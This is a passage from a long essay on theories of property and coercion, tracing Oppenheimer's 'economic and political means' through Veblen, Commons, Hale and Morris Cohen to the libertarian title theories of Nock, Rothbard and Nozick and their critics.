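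Crops that crossed the Atlantic after Columbus provided a natural experiment, because they changed both how much the land could yield and how cereal yields compared with those of roots. Hierarchy increased with the advantage of cereals over roots, but not with total yield. The locations of ancient cities, temples and palaces fit the same pattern, as does a comparison of radiocarbon-dated archaeological sites from before and after the spread of farming. Each test has gaps, and for most of them the researchers acknowledge that some unmeasured feature of geography could explain the results. But the results are similar even though the datasets have different weaknesses.

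This is good evidence for Oppenheimer's claim that there must first be goods worth taking, and his remark about grain and beer even points to storage as the reason. But it is not evidence for conquest, because a society gets the same score for hierarchy whether its rulers invaded from the steppe or began as the richest family in the village. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive roots and tubers "a curse of plenty" because they prevented states from emerging and held back economic development. Oppenheimer would have had more sympathy for cassava growers who were beyond the reach of tax collectors.

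### How closed land makes workers

By Oppenheimer's definitions, a large landed estate is a use of the political means, as tribute and taxes are, even if the owner never uses force against anyone. Murray Rothbard borrowed Oppenheimer's two terms, as did the American essayist Albert Jay Nock, but Rothbard did not object to large estates as such.

In his 1927 essay, Oppenheimer argued that a thousand hectares bring a landowner no income unless other people till them, and that nobody will till them on poor terms while he can have a farm of his own. The owner therefore needs people without land. He gets them when large estates cover so much of the country that settlers have nowhere to go. Oppenheimer held that conquerors created the large estate and the labouring class together, because neither is possible without the other. He quoted Turgot and Marx, and cited Adam Smith, to support the premise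 that no class of wage-earners can exist while free land remains.

Economists now use the term "threat point" for what a party gets if a bargain fails. Suppose a family could grow forty sacks of grain a year on its own plot and needs twenty to survive. While land is free, no employer can hire the family for less than forty. Once the land is closed, a family with only one landowner to deal with must accept anything above twenty. He can keep up to twenty sacks that the family would have had, although nobody has drawn a weapon since the closing. Employers who compete for workers will bid the wage up again, so the loss depends on how many landless people are looking for work.

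Oppenheimer used this to explain the misery of the early factory towns. Landless labourers arrived in large numbers from the great estates and pulled wages down. As the towns grew, each new wave of migrants was smaller in proportion to the workers already there, and wages recovered. He gave trade unions little of the credit. He also recalled predicting, some twenty years earlier, that American wages would rise enormously if mass immigration from Eastern Europe stopped. The First World War and the restrictive laws that followed stopped it, and wages rose. But almost any theory of wages predicts a rise when labour becomes scarce. His explanation is distinctive because it also claims that nearly all the migrants came from regions of large estates, such as Ireland, southern Italy and Germany east of the Elbe, and few from countries of small farms.

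### Enough land for everyone

Oppenheimer thought simple arithmetic disproved one possible defense of property. According to this defense, free peasants settled side by side until their farms filled the land, and latecomers had to work for others.

In the 1927 version, Oppenheimer estimated that an independent peasant household needs about one hectare per person, or five to seven hectares for a family. At that rate, the earth's cultivable land could support four to eight times the world's population, depending on which geographer's figures he used. Even crowded Germany could have held twice its rural population as independent peasants, yet more than half of its rural people owned no land. He concluded that peaceful settlement would have filled only an eighth to a quarter of the available land. Since free land had run out, he argued, a ruling class must have closed it off. He called the resulting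 scarcity "legal" as opposed to "natural".

*The State* sets out the calculation. Germany had 34 million hectares of farmland and an agricultural population of 17 million, or ten hectares for a family of five. For the world, the English edition gives 73.2 billion hectares and 1.8 billion people. The land figure must be a misprint, since it exceeds the planet's surface area, including the oceans. The calculation works with 7.32 billion hectares. At about seven and a half hectares each, 360 million families would need 2.7 billion hectares, leaving almost two-thirds of the land empty, as Oppenheimer says.

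Even the corrected figure is about half of all the dry land on earth, which is a high estimate of the land a peasant could farm. The upper estimate of 1927 is impossible, because eight hectares for each of 1.8 billion people comes to over 14 billion hectares, nearly all the dry land on earth, including deserts and ice caps. Still, half of Oppenheimer's lower estimate would have been enough land for twice the people then alive, so he was probably right that peasants had not filled the earth one family farm at a time.

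That does not prove that conquerors had closed it. Oppenheimer wrote that there was "only one other possibility", but there are several. A world average conceals local crowding, and empty land in Siberia was no use to a labourer in Saxony who could not pay for the journey. Peasants can lose their farms through debt or sell them after a bad harvest, and buyers can assemble a large estate without conquest.

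Oppenheimer's own chapter on herdsmen contains a more damaging example. He reports that among the Lapps of Norway, a family needed three hundred reindeer, and anyone with only a hundred had to work for a richer man. The pasture was open to the poor man, but he lacked animals, just as a would-be peasant may lack an ox, a plough and food until the harvest. Oppenheimer replied that such differences stay small because heirs divide the herds and luck changes. That may be true, but a man can still end up working for another while land is free, which contradicts the premise Oppenheimer took from Turgot.

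A narrower conclusion remains, and it is still awkward for Bastiat. Natural scarcity and thrift alone cannot explain landlessness on the scale of Oppenheimer's Germany. Where lords had seized the land, or governments had granted it in huge blocks, as Oppenheimer said they did in America and the European colonies, the worker's weak position was partly the result of force.

### Rent on conquered land

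*The State* compares lords who lived off conquered peasants to bee-keepers, and treats the landlord whose ancestors seized a valley as the last of them. At first the lord took everything except what the peasants needed to survive. As estates grew and scattered, this required too many overseers, so lords settled for a fixed charge and let the peasant keep the rest of his crop. Oppenheimer regarded this change as the abolition of slavery and one of the great advances in history. The peasant now had rights, and he worked harder because he kept the extra grain.

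The tenants in the valley sign their leases freely, but Oppenheimer still regards their rent as tribute. He argues that economic need now forces labour out of people as effectively as political right once did. In his view, the rent is political means to the extent that the tenants pay it because they cannot get land elsewhere. Any part that pays for drains or barns the landlord built himself is an equivalent exchange.

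The answer therefore depends less on the conquest than on whether tenants can get land elsewhere. If equally good land lay free in the next valley, tenants would leave before they paid much for bare soil, and the landlord would gain almost nothing from the conquest. If nobody had ever conquered the valley but one family had bought up all the farms within reach, its tenants would be as badly placed as the victims of a conquest. The same reasoning applies to the wage of a landless worker.

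Rent on fertile land is harder to explain with Oppenheimer's theory. He noted that a household on very good ground could manage with half the usual area or less. People would pay extra for such ground even if all average land were free, so the closing of the land does not explain that part of the rent. His definitions do not settle who should receive it, since neither the landlord nor the tenant made the soil fertile.

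Under Bastiat's principles, we would have to search the archives to find out how the landlord's family got the valley. Oppenheimer wanted to abolish the large estate and open the land to settlers, rather than return it to the heirs of the dispossessed. The state would keep its laws and officials but no longer serve one class, and he called such a state a "freemen's citizenship". By his reasoning, a landlord who bought the valley last year at the full market price is in no better position than the conqueror's heir, because he paid the seller but gave the tenants nothing in return for keeping them off the land.

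## Institutional economists and legal realists, from 1899: property as delegated force

Oppenheimer explained the landlord's income by a past conquest. Around 1900, several American writers began to ask instead what ownership allows people to do in the present. The economists among them became known as institutionalists because they studied laws, customs and organisations rather than treating the market as part of nature. The lawyers became known as legal realists because they looked at what judges and officials do and distrusted deductions from legal doctrine. The work of both groups suggested that an owner's income depends on force today, even if nobody used force to get the property.

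### Veblen's division between business and industry

The economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), described societies such as feudal Europe and Japan, where custom kept the upper classes out of industrial work and reserved honourable employments for them, above all warfare. In *Industrial and Pecuniary Employments* (1901) he made a similar distinction within modern business, which involves no fighting. Industrial work shapes materials and things, while pecuniary work deals in market values through buying, selling and trying to influence what others think a thing is worth. Veblen held that a person can grow rich by pecuniary work whether or not the community gains anything.

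Veblen's clearest example was the speculator, who can bet on the community's loss as easily as on its gain. He added land agents and company promoters and, with less confidence, lawyers, brokers and bankers. He thought the ordinary businessman differed from the speculator only in degree. His distinction therefore separates activities within lawful, respectable business, and one person may do both kinds.

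Veblen thought economists had missed this because they believed in a natural order in which everyone receives the equivalent of what he contributes. Whenever they found a regular income, they looked for a productive service to explain it. But effort and product have no common unit, Veblen argued, and measuring both by market price doesn't help, because labour and tools get their price from the price of what they produce. This is a problem for Bastiat, who measured services by what free people would pay for them, and a worse one for Oppenheimer, whose definition of economic means requires an equal exchange. Veblen applied the point to factory workers too. Employers pay mechanics for work that helps sell goods, so a mechanic's wage is no better evidence that he is useful to society than a banker's fee is that the banker is.

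A firm needs shrewd managers because its rivals have them. Veblen thought that if all managers became equally less shrewd, the community would not necessarily have fewer goods, whereas it would if all mechanics became less able. He also thought that owners do harm that is easy to overlook, because they can delay a sensible combination of factories while they manoeuvre for a better position, and nobody sees the goods that the factories would have made.

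Veblen drew the division between industrial work and buying and selling too sharply. A merchant who buys grain where it is plentiful and sells it where people are hungry is useful. Veblen would have credited this to the carting, which is industrial work. But the carters will not know where to go unless someone finds out where grain is scarce and risks money on being right. Veblen was more convincing about gains that come only from outdoing a rival. Such gains need not involve force or fraud, so Bastiat's definition of plunder does not cover them.

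Veblen distinguished ownership from techniques of production such as smelting iron. All pecuniary work presupposes ownership. The businessman decides which methods a factory will use because he can refuse to let anyone run it any other way.

### Commons and the official behind the owner

John R. Commons, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, studied this power to refuse. While helping legislative committees draft bills, he had found that courts would uphold almost anything they considered "reasonable", so he and his students read several centuries of decisions to find out what judges meant by the word. In *Legal Foundations of Capitalism*, Commons (1924) argued that property had once meant holding physical objects exclusively for one's own use, but that between 1872 and 1897 the Supreme Court of the United States came to treat it as control over limited resources that other people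 need. A farmer who eats his own grain has property in the older sense, while a railway company's tracks are property in the newer sense because they earn money through the company's power to withhold them from people with goods to ship.

Officials enforce this power to withhold. Commons sorted the rules they enforce by four verbs: what a person must or must not do, what he may do without interference, what he can do with the help of collective power, and what he cannot expect that power to do for him. The raider must not enter the disputed field. The farmer may plant wheat there or leave it fallow, and he can have the sheriff remove the raider. He cannot expect the sheriff to force a labourer back to the harvest or to stop a neighbour from selling cheaper grain.

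An owner has delegated force in the sense that a private decision determines when the state will act. The sheriff comes if the farmer objects to someone walking across the field, but not if the farmer has given permission. Commons counted Bastiat among the first economists to start from human wills and dealings instead of from commodities or feelings. But Bastiat put property before law, while Commons thought that modern intangible property arose solely from legal rules.

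### Hale's argument from the bag of peanuts to the factory

Robert Hale, who had trained in law and economics, taught at Columbia University. Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, records that Hale occasionally corresponded with Commons and was a leading critic of how courts valued public utilities. Hale's 1923 essay is a review of a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to enforce contracts, regulate monopoly prices and prevent private compulsion, but mostly to leave industry alone. He believed that people would face little coercion under such a system.

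Carver had written that a government protecting property only stops non-owners from using force against owners. Hale replied that it also stops them from using the property peacefully. If a man walks into an unfenced orchard and picks an apple while the owner is asleep, he has attacked nobody, but the police will still stop him, by force if he resists.

The owner can lift the legal prohibition on using his property, and can charge for doing so. In one of Hale's examples, a customer pays five cents for legal permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts. The same reasoning applies to a worker who owns nothing. He has to eat, and no law forbids eating in general, but somebody owns each piece of food in the community. He could grow his own, but somebody also owns each plot of ground. He could make goods to sell, but he would need machinery, and its owners usually let people use it only if they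 give up any claim to the product. Unless someone gives him food, he has to accept some employer's terms. Hale concluded that the law of property coerces him into working.

A single employer may not have much power over a worker. Hale wrote that an employer's threat to withhold wages is effective in proportion to the difficulty of finding another job.

Hale argued that customers are under pressure too. He compared the price of a factory's product to a tax on tobacco, which a smoker can escape by giving up smoking. Carver saw a difference, because the government has not produced the tobacco. Hale answered that an absentee factory owner has not produced anything either. He added that providing a service affects whether the owner deserves the money, but not whether he collected it by coercion.

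Workers and customers can put pressure on owners in turn by withholding their labour or cash. Hale wrote that an owner would feed his workers even if they had no such power, just as he feeds his horses to keep them fit for work. Anything above that comes from his generosity or from his fear that they will leave. Good wages are therefore also a result of coercion. Hale described most incomes the same way, as the price people receive for not using their coercive weapons. He argued that even what Carver called a worker's "productivity" was the damage the worker could do by leaving, since economists measured it by how far output would fall if a marginal worker took his place.

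Hale knew that readers would object to his use of the word "coercion". He imagined a driver who demands a thousand dollars from a pedestrian in return for taking care not to run him over. Most people would call this a threat, because the driver already has a duty to take care. But if coercion means threatening to breach a legal duty, no legal system can permit private coercion, whatever its laws. If it means threatening to breach a moral duty, we have to decide that the pressure is wrong before we call it coercive, and cannot then condemn it for being coercive. Hale used the word without moral judgement, and wrote that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it". Philosophers have since proposed other ways to tell threats from offers.

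In his most contested claim, about the transfer of rights, Hale argued that if a government took control of a factory from its owner and gave it to officials or a workers' organisation, this "would neither add to nor subtract from the constraint" that people exercise with the government's help. Somebody would still decide who may enter the factory and on what terms.

That is plausible for a factory but not for every legal change. When a patent expires, courts stop enforcing the right to exclude, and nobody inherits it. When a government repeals a tariff, customs officers stop threatening importers, and no one else takes over the threat. Legislators can therefore reduce constraint as well as move it. They can also add to it by creating a monopoly in a trade that anyone could enter before.

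### Morris Cohen's owners as rulers

Hale compared prices with taxes, and the philosopher Morris Cohen compared owners with governments. Roman lawyers had distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), Cohen argued that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". A property right is a relation between people because it lets the owner exclude others. If my neighbour needs something of mine to live, I can make him do what I want.

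Cohen noted that the connection was obvious under feudalism, when a baron held court on his land and could decide whom his ward would marry. Modern owners have no such powers, but courts do more than protect what they already have. When a court rules that a gas company is entitled to a return of six per cent, it assigns the company a share of goods that nobody has made yet. Cohen called this a power to tax the future product.

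The comparison is limited because a worker can usually change employers more easily than countries, and competing landlords cannot set rents as a government sets taxes. Cohen answered that steelworkers and miners who needed a job had little freedom to bargain, and that some medieval subjects had as much freedom when they accepted a lord. He gave no figures, and his claim cannot be equally true of every trade.

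Cohen wanted to hold property law to the standards we apply to governments, not to abolish property. Some form of government is always necessary, he wrote, and the same may be true of economic compulsion. He found some truth in most of the usual defences of property. Protecting possession gives people security, so he doubted it would be just to evict a family who had held land in good faith since an ancestor stole it in the time of William the Conqueror. Letting people keep what they make encourages them to work, although nobody can calculate how much of a table's value is due to the carpenter, the lumberman or the policeman who kept the peace while they worked. On this view, the landlord of a conquered valley may well keep his land, but he has duties to his tenants, much as the owner of a city tenement must light the halls and mend the roof.

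Cohen also rejected the principle behind Bastiat's test for legal plunder, that a community may not do to an owner what would be wrong for a neighbour to do. He called it "a sheer fallacy". A neighbour may not force a man to give up his ancestral home, but a community may if it needs the land badly enough. Cohen thought that the state should generally pay for what it takes, but that justice does not always require this. Brewers lost millions when Prohibition began, and a manufacturer has no claim to compensation when the government removes a tariff. Freeing slaves destroys what the law had treated as their masters' property, and Cohen was inclined to agree with Ralph Waldo Emerson that the slaves should receive compensation first.

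Cohen admitted that he had no theory of where justified confiscation ends, and suggested only that the state should protect security of possession and avoid unnecessary shocks. By that standard alone, emancipating slaves looks worse than a small theft, because it upsets more settled expectations than almost any other reform. Cohen replied that a shock may be justified where the existing security contains a large element of injustice. That is sensible, but it requires knowing what makes a holding unjust, which was Bastiat's original question.

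### What is left of the line between making and taking

If Hale is right about enforcement, a burglar with a crowbar and a householder who can call the police both rely on force, so force alone cannot distinguish them.

Consent also becomes less reliable. The landless worker agrees to his wage, but the law of property has narrowed his options. He might earn a higher wage only because he had more power to refuse, without having produced more.

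Hale's argument leaves the other two tests intact. We can still ask whether the taker gave something in return, because Hale treated service as a separate matter that bears on justification. We can also ask whether total output rose or fell. A defender of the old distinction may also appeal to title, and say that the police are right to side with the householder because the silver is his. But the difference between the two men then depends on title, and Hale thought legislators could alter the legal rules that give people their bargaining power. They might distribute that power differently, or let owners use it only if they pay high wages or charge low prices. He did not think every such change would be wise, because some unequal incomes encourage production and people who have paid full price for a right suffer when they lose it.

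His list of weapons mixes two kinds of threat that a theory of production ought to keep apart. A worker who withholds his labour takes away something that exists only because he supplies it, and without him there would be less grain. A landowner who calls on the government to lock up a bare field keeps people away from ground that would be there without him. Both threats can bring in an income. So can a gang's threats against a shopkeeper, but he would be better off if the gang disappeared, unless a worse one arrived.

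Asking what would happen if someone disappeared therefore recovers part of Oppenheimer's distinction without relying on a history of conquest. The test is rough, because the owner may also have drained the field, and if nobody could keep others out, people might graze their animals on the growing crop. Someone might have to keep them out, though not necessarily this owner or in return for this rent.

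### A kidney and a charge against markets

Zwolinski thinks that Hale's reasoning proves too much. In *Are Markets Coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026; summarised in the newsletter bleedingheartlibertarian), he considers a person who refuses to donate a kidney to a dying patient. The refusal rests on a state-enforced right to exclude others from one's body, and it narrows the patient's options. If these features make property coercive, then the person who keeps his kidney is coercing the patient, and a person who refuses sex is coercing whoever wants it. Zwolinski takes these results as a reason to reject Hale's concept of coercion.

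Hale wrote that the law neither creates nor destroys a worker's actual power to withhold labour, so perhaps his argument concerns only external property, which depends on the law. Zwolinski answers that Hale called the withholding of labour coercion anyway, and that states punish assault and kidnapping more severely than trespass. Zwolinski is right. A free worker can walk out partly because the police would stop his employer from holding him by force, whereas under slavery the same man could not leave.

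Zwolinski objects more broadly that a concept cannot distinguish anything if it applies everywhere. If legal change only moves coercion around, Sweden and North Korea have the same amount of it, and nobody can use the concept to say what is wrong with North Korea. A much earlier reviewer of Hale's book *Freedom Through Law* (1952) connected it with a way of thinking that ends by treating socialism as perfect freedom, in a review that Mises Daily has since republished. That conclusion does not follow from Hale's 1923 essay, in which public control of a factory is exactly as coercive as private control.

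The complaint matters again because Hale has new admirers. They include progressive scholars in the Law and Political Economy movement, who study how legal rules distribute economic power, and post-liberal conservatives, who blame liberal individualism for many of modern society's ills. Duncan Kennedy (2018), in *Stakes of Law or Hale and Foucault*, writes that Hale's analysis retains its power, and describes the rules of property, contract and tort as "rules of the game of economic struggle".

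Zwolinski finds two different arguments in this revival. The first condemns markets because they coerce and coercion is bad. The journalist Sohrab Ahmari, who calls market relations a kind of tyranny, leans toward this argument. The second defends regulation on the ground that markets and governments both coerce, so coercion is no reason to prefer a market. Much of the Law and Political Economy movement argues this way, as does the conservative law professor Adrian Vermeule, who says that "power is always conserved". The two arguments are hard to combine, because if coercion cancels out between markets and governments, it cannot also be a special fault of markets. When a patent expires or a tariff is repealed, the state also withdraws a power to exclude without giving it to anyone else, which counts against Vermeule's version.

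### Zwolinski's scale, and a defence of Hale

Zwolinski accepts more of Hale's view than his kidney example might suggest. Like Hale, he calls property's state-backed restrictions coercion, and he thinks an observer can recognise them without deciding who is in the right. He judges separately how much the coercion matters, by asking how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how direct the compulsion is.

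A worker in a company town, with one employer and a wage that barely keeps him alive, faces serious coercion by every measure. A worker who can choose among many employers, and can draw unemployment insurance while he looks, faces much less, although the same property law applies to both. When an employer makes staff give up their right to sue and accept private arbitration, the degree of coercion depends partly on how many other employers demand the same.

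Regulations also differ in how coercive they are. A safety rule restricts employers slightly and protects workers from grave dangers, whereas a licensing law that shuts poor people out of a trade can deprive them of their livelihood. Zwolinski thinks comparing degrees of coercion defends markets better than claiming that voluntary exchange is never coercive, because it explains why competition is preferable to monopoly. A commenter on bleedingheartlibertarian pointed out that if coercion requires institutional backing, the definition leaves out a bandit who acts alone. Zwolinski treats the mugger as a clear case of serious coercion, so the definition needs repair, though the scale can be used without it.

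A defender of Hale can answer much of this. The donor's refusal is coercive only in a sense that carries no blame, and Hale could consistently say that the state should protect it. He even granted that another word might suit ordinary conversation better when a person takes payment for making a sacrifice. He also didn't think all societies were equally free. Right after denying that a transfer of control changes the amount of constraint, he wrote that it might increase or reduce people's actual power of free initiative. Traffic police constrain drivers but also help them get about, and whether other restrictions do the same depends on the facts. Hale's remark about the difficulty of finding another job is an early version of Zwolinski's question about alternatives. In Hale's later work, Samuels finds a standard for judging policy, the net enlargement of liberty.

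The argument also had a practical use that did not require measuring coercion. In the 1920s the Supreme Court struck down a minimum-wage law as an interference with freedom of contract. If an employer's bargaining power also comes from legal compulsion, opponents of such a law cannot win just by pointing out that it compels somebody, and both sides have to argue about its effects.

Hale's account of coercion describes markets without condemning them, though his choice of word makes it easy to think otherwise. Samuels, a sympathetic interpreter, concedes that almost nobody can use "coercion" without emotion, and that Hale himself often combined his neutral propositions with value judgements in favour of government action.

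Zwolinski's scale also puts the seven test cases in an unfamiliar order. Protection money ranks near the top, because the gang directly threatens a man's livelihood and he has no alternative. The landless worker's wage could fall almost anywhere, depending on how many landowners want his labour. Rent on conquered land could too, and the conquest itself makes no difference. A tariff on cloth ranks low if shoppers can easily afford domestic cloth. The tax for police and the tax for transfers tie, since each takes the same sum under the same penalty, although Bastiat considered the first an exchange and the second plunder.

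Burglary ranks strangely low on this scale. If a thief takes the spare silver while a rich family is away, the family loses little that it needs, can easily buy more, and has not had to obey anyone. The employer in the company town ranks far higher than the thief, even if the employer acquired all his property honestly. The scale usefully measures how heavily one person's power bears on another, but we also need to know who owned the silver to explain why the thief should return it.

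## Libertarians rebuild the line on just title, 1935 to 1982

American libertarians, who would allow force only in defence of people and their property, asked first who owned the silver. They kept Oppenheimer's names for the two means of getting wealth, but between 1935 and 1982 they gave the distinction a new basis, just title.

### Nock and the two monopolies

In *Our Enemy The State*, Nock (1935) started from Oppenheimer's distinction between the economic and political means and called the State the organisation of the political means. He reserved the word "government" for an institution that only secures people's freedom and safety, and he thought the American settlers had never set one up. He argued that people satisfy their needs with the least possible exertion, so they will seek tariffs, concessions and land grants as long as a State exists to provide them, and that a socialist State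 would only change who received these benefits.

Like Oppenheimer, Nock thought the trouble began with land. A State that grants land gives the holder two monopolies. The first, over use-value, lets the holder keep others off and keep whatever labour on the land yields. The second is over economic rent, which is what a site will fetch because several people want it. Dutch settlers bought Manhattan for twenty-four dollars' worth of trinkets, and as more people arrived and competed for lots, the holders collected the increase in rent. Nock remarked that Trinity Church's land in New York would bring in the same rent if its owners had never worked on it.

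He found support in colonial New England for Oppenheimer's view that employers need people without land. Landlords there could hardly keep tenants, because immigrants preferred to move on to unclaimed land and farm for themselves.

Nock's definition of rent causes him difficulty. If rent arises whenever two people compete for a piece of land, it would arise in Manhattan under any political system, and somebody would have to receive it. Nock was sympathetic to the remedy proposed by Henry George, the American reformer who wanted the community to collect economic rent as a tax. But that tax needs a collector who can evict people who don't pay, which is hard to reconcile with Nock's view of the State as an enemy.

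### Rothbard replaces equivalence with title

In the Mises Institute's *Anatomy of the State*, Rothbard describes the economic means as production and voluntary exchange. A footnote quotes Oppenheimer's original wording, "equivalent exchange", but Rothbard does not comment on the difference. On libertarianism.org, *Oppenheimer, "The State"* likewise presents "production and voluntary exchange" as Oppenheimer's own idea.

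The change looks small, since most people would call a fair swap both equivalent and voluntary. It also removes a problem, because nobody now has to weigh a surgeon's hours against a porter's. But an exchange is voluntary in Rothbard's sense only if each party rightfully owns what he hands over, so he needed a theory of title. Watner's *Spooner vs. Liberty* (1975) sets out its two premises, that each person owns his own body and that whoever first finds an unused thing and occupies or transforms it owns that thing. Watner stresses that libertarians need such a test because they cannot let the State decide who owns what. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard traced every just holding back through gifts and sales to somebody who had put an unowned thing to use.

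Rothbard illustrates wages with a man called Polk, who buys logs for forty ounces of gold, pays three men twenty ounces each to take them downriver, and sells them for 110. Polk keeps ten ounces, which pay him for waiting and for the risk. Rothbard wrote that the three men could have bought the logs themselves if they had saved the money and been willing to wait for a sale that might never come. Oppenheimer would have asked why three able men had no land of their own to farm. Rothbard thought their lack of land mattered only if somebody had robbed them of it or was keeping them off land that nobody had ever used.

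The landless family has to accept little more than twenty sacks of grain from the only landowner within reach, although it could grow forty on a plot of its own. Oppenheimer saw the political means at work here, but Rothbard would first ask how the landowner got his land. If the landowner's ancestors were the first to plough all of it, or bought it from the people who were, then in Rothbard's view he has taken nothing from the family, and a wage of twenty-one sacks is as just as one of forty.

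Nock and Rothbard also differed on rent. Nock regarded the value of a bare site as a gain from law, whereas Rothbard held that it belonged to the first user and his successors. The Mises Institute notes that Rothbard had earlier criticised the idea, which he found in George's followers, that society owns the land. He argued that society had no claim to the ground because it had made no use of it before the pioneer arrived.

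Rothbard still condemned two kinds of landlord. The first claims land that nobody has ever used and keeps settlers off it. Once land has been used, though, Rothbard thought its owner could leave it idle forever, just as he could keep a watch in a drawer. The second kind collects rent on conquered land, which Rothbard called feudalism, and he considered the rent tribute. He argued that this landlord wrongs whoever farms the land today, so the current tenants should get it without paying, even if they are not descended from the original victims.

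Rothbard and Oppenheimer both side with the tenants in the conquered valley, but they disagree about a valley that one family bought farm by farm from willing sellers. On Rothbard's theory, the tenants there have no complaint, no matter how few alternatives they have.

Rothbard's treatment of conquest has the odd result that a more thorough conquest leaves a safer title. A conqueror's heir who still has tenants loses the valley to them. But if his great-grandfather evicted all the tenants and nobody can trace their descendants, he keeps it, because Rothbard leaves stolen property with an innocent holder when no victim or victim's heir can be found.

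### Force in defence of a just holding

Hale had argued that a burglar and a householder both rely on force. Rothbard could agree but deny that this matters. He imagined a passer-by who sees one man seize another by the wrist and pull off his watch. Without knowing the watch's history, the passer-by cannot tell whether this is a robbery or an owner recovering a watch that the other man stole last week. In the sense that matters to Rothbard, force is therefore expropriation when it seizes a just holding, but not when it defends one.

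He thought free-market economists who merely defended existing property could not answer a king who turned his rule into private ownership. In his example, rebels in the imaginary country of Ruritania are about to overthrow a king who has seized his subjects' land. Before dissolving the government, the king divides the whole country among himself and eleven relatives. He then tells the rebels that he has abolished taxes, that each of the twelve will now charge rent, and that anyone who interferes is violating private property. To reject his claim, the rebels need a reason to say that the land was never his to divide.

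The story is a good argument for having some theory of title. It also shows how much Rothbard's theory depends on history. Suppose that in the neighbouring country twelve families settled empty land, own all of it today, and charge residents the same rents and impose the same conditions on them. A resident who knew nothing of the past could not tell which country he was in, yet Rothbard would have him obey the landlords in one and expropriate them in the other.

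### Nozick's three principles and the proviso

Nozick gave the theory its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A principle of justice in acquisition states how people may come to own unowned things, and a principle of justice in transfer states how they may pass them on. A person is entitled to a holding if and only if he got it by repeated applications of these two principles. A third principle, of rectification, deals with holdings that people got in other ways, such as by theft, fraud or enslavement.

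Nozick's theory judges a distribution by how it came about, not by whether it fits a pattern such as equality or merit. He asked readers to start from whatever distribution they thought just. In his example, a million people then each pay twenty-five cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. If the spectators were entitled to their quarters, Nozick could not see who had grounds for complaint.

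Nozick's argument depends on his first principle, justice in acquisition, and he was cautious about it. Read strictly, Locke's demand that a person leave enough and as good for others forbids all private land once land becomes scarce. Whoever takes the last free plot wrongs the next person, who finds none left. Whoever took the plot before that also did wrong, because he left the next person unable to take land without wronging someone. The same reasoning applies to each earlier taker, back to the first settler.

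Nozick therefore adopted a weaker condition, now usually called the Lockean proviso, which Rothbard's rule does not include. Taking something out of common use creates a full property right only if it leaves no one else worse off than if the thing had stayed in common use. Losing the chance to claim it does not count as being worse off. The condition still applies after the property is sold, so a man who owns the only waterhole in a desert because all the others have dried up may not charge what he likes. Nozick thought private ownership makes people so much more productive that markets would rarely violate the condition.

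G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, objected that Nozick compared the non-owner's position only with a world in which nobody owned the land, and gave no good reason to ignore other alternatives. Suppose a man and a woman live off common land and each gets ten sacks a year. He encloses all of it, organises the work better, pays her eleven sacks and keeps nineteen. This satisfies Nozick's condition, because she gets more than she did before. But if she had enclosed the land first, she might have had the nineteen. If the two had owned it jointly, she could have refused to let him reorganise the work without a larger share.

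The philosopher David Schmidtz offers a different defense of appropriation. He argues that people often ruin a scarce resource that is open to everyone, so leaving some for latecomers may require letting somebody own it. This is a sound argument against open access to a fishery, but it supports private ownership no more than it supports a village limiting its members' catch.

### How far first use reaches

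A first user has to own some definite thing, but its limits are hard to define. Rothbard mocked the idea that Columbus could have owned an empty continent by landing on it. Even an explorer who walked all the way around it would own only the boundary he had walked. If Mr Green holds legal title to an estate whose north-west corner nobody has ever worked, a settler may move into that corner and Green may not remove him.

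These answers work best for ploughed land, where the furrows show what somebody has used, and settle less about a hunting ground or a summer pasture. Rothbard knew that use need not involve ploughing, since his book cites a study of nomadic tribes in southern Persia who held the same land in turn, according to a calendar of migration. But if grazing for six weeks a year counts as use, the first user gains a right to the land for those six weeks, and other people may still acquire rights to it for the rest of the year.

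Nozick doubted that mixing labour with a thing explained ownership. He asked why a man who pours his tomato juice into the sea gains the sea instead of losing the juice. If labour creates a claim because it adds value, the worker might be entitled only to the added value.

Rothbard argued that either a sculptor owns the statue he has carved, or some other group may seize it, or everyone in the world owns an equal share. Few people would accept the second or third answer. He then argued that a pioneer who clears a field is like the sculptor, because both transform matter rather than create it. The comparison weakens when the land's value comes mostly from its location. Clearing a lot in Manhattan did not create the demand for it, and Nock would have let the pioneer keep the value of the clearing but not the rent from the site.

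Rothbard replied that nobody else had a better claim, since nobody else had used the land. That may be enough to let the pioneer stay when he arrives, but it is a weaker reason for letting his heirs exclude everyone born later.

### G. A. Cohen's charge of circularity

Libertarians usually defend private property in the name of freedom. G. A. Cohen answered with the case of a homeless man who wants to pitch his tent in somebody's large back garden. If he tries, the police will probably remove him. The state has interfered with something he wanted to do, so property has reduced his freedom while protecting the owner's.

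A libertarian may say that this isn't a loss of freedom, because the man had no right to be in the garden. G. A. Cohen pointed out that, on that definition, a justly imprisoned murderer has not lost his freedom either. The definition also makes the argument from freedom to property circular. If interference restricts freedom only when it violates somebody's rights, we must know who owns the garden before we can say whose freedom is at stake. Nozick's definition of "voluntary" has the same problem. He held that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights, so an appeal to voluntary exchange cannot show that the employer rightly owned the factory.

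Rothbard can escape this circle. He defined freedom as the absence of invasion of a person's just property, but he derived just property from self-ownership and first use, not from freedom. Whether an act is "voluntary" or "coercive" then depends on who justly owns what. This is consistent, but calling a market "free" no longer adds anything to the case for property, so the two premises have to be justified without it.

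Rothbard defended self-ownership by elimination. If people do not own themselves, then either some people own others or everyone owns an equal share of everyone. The first treats people unequally, and under the second nobody could act without the whole world's permission. The philosopher George Mavrodes suggested another possibility, that nobody owns anybody. Rothbard answered that ownership means control, so without it nobody could do anything and the human race would soon die out. But people can control things they do not own, as the thief in Zwolinski's example controls a stolen purse. One can also hold that assault is wrong because it hurts and humiliates people, without calling their bodies property. Even if people do own themselves, that alone does not give them ownership of land.

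### When most titles are tainted

A theory that judges holdings by their history must account for past theft. Karl Hess, who had worked with the Republican senator Barry Goldwater before becoming an anarchist, wrote in The Libertarian Forum (1969) that libertarians should not defend everything now called private property, because much of it was stolen. Rothbard, who edited the newsletter, agreed in "Confiscation and the Homestead Principle", published in the same issue.

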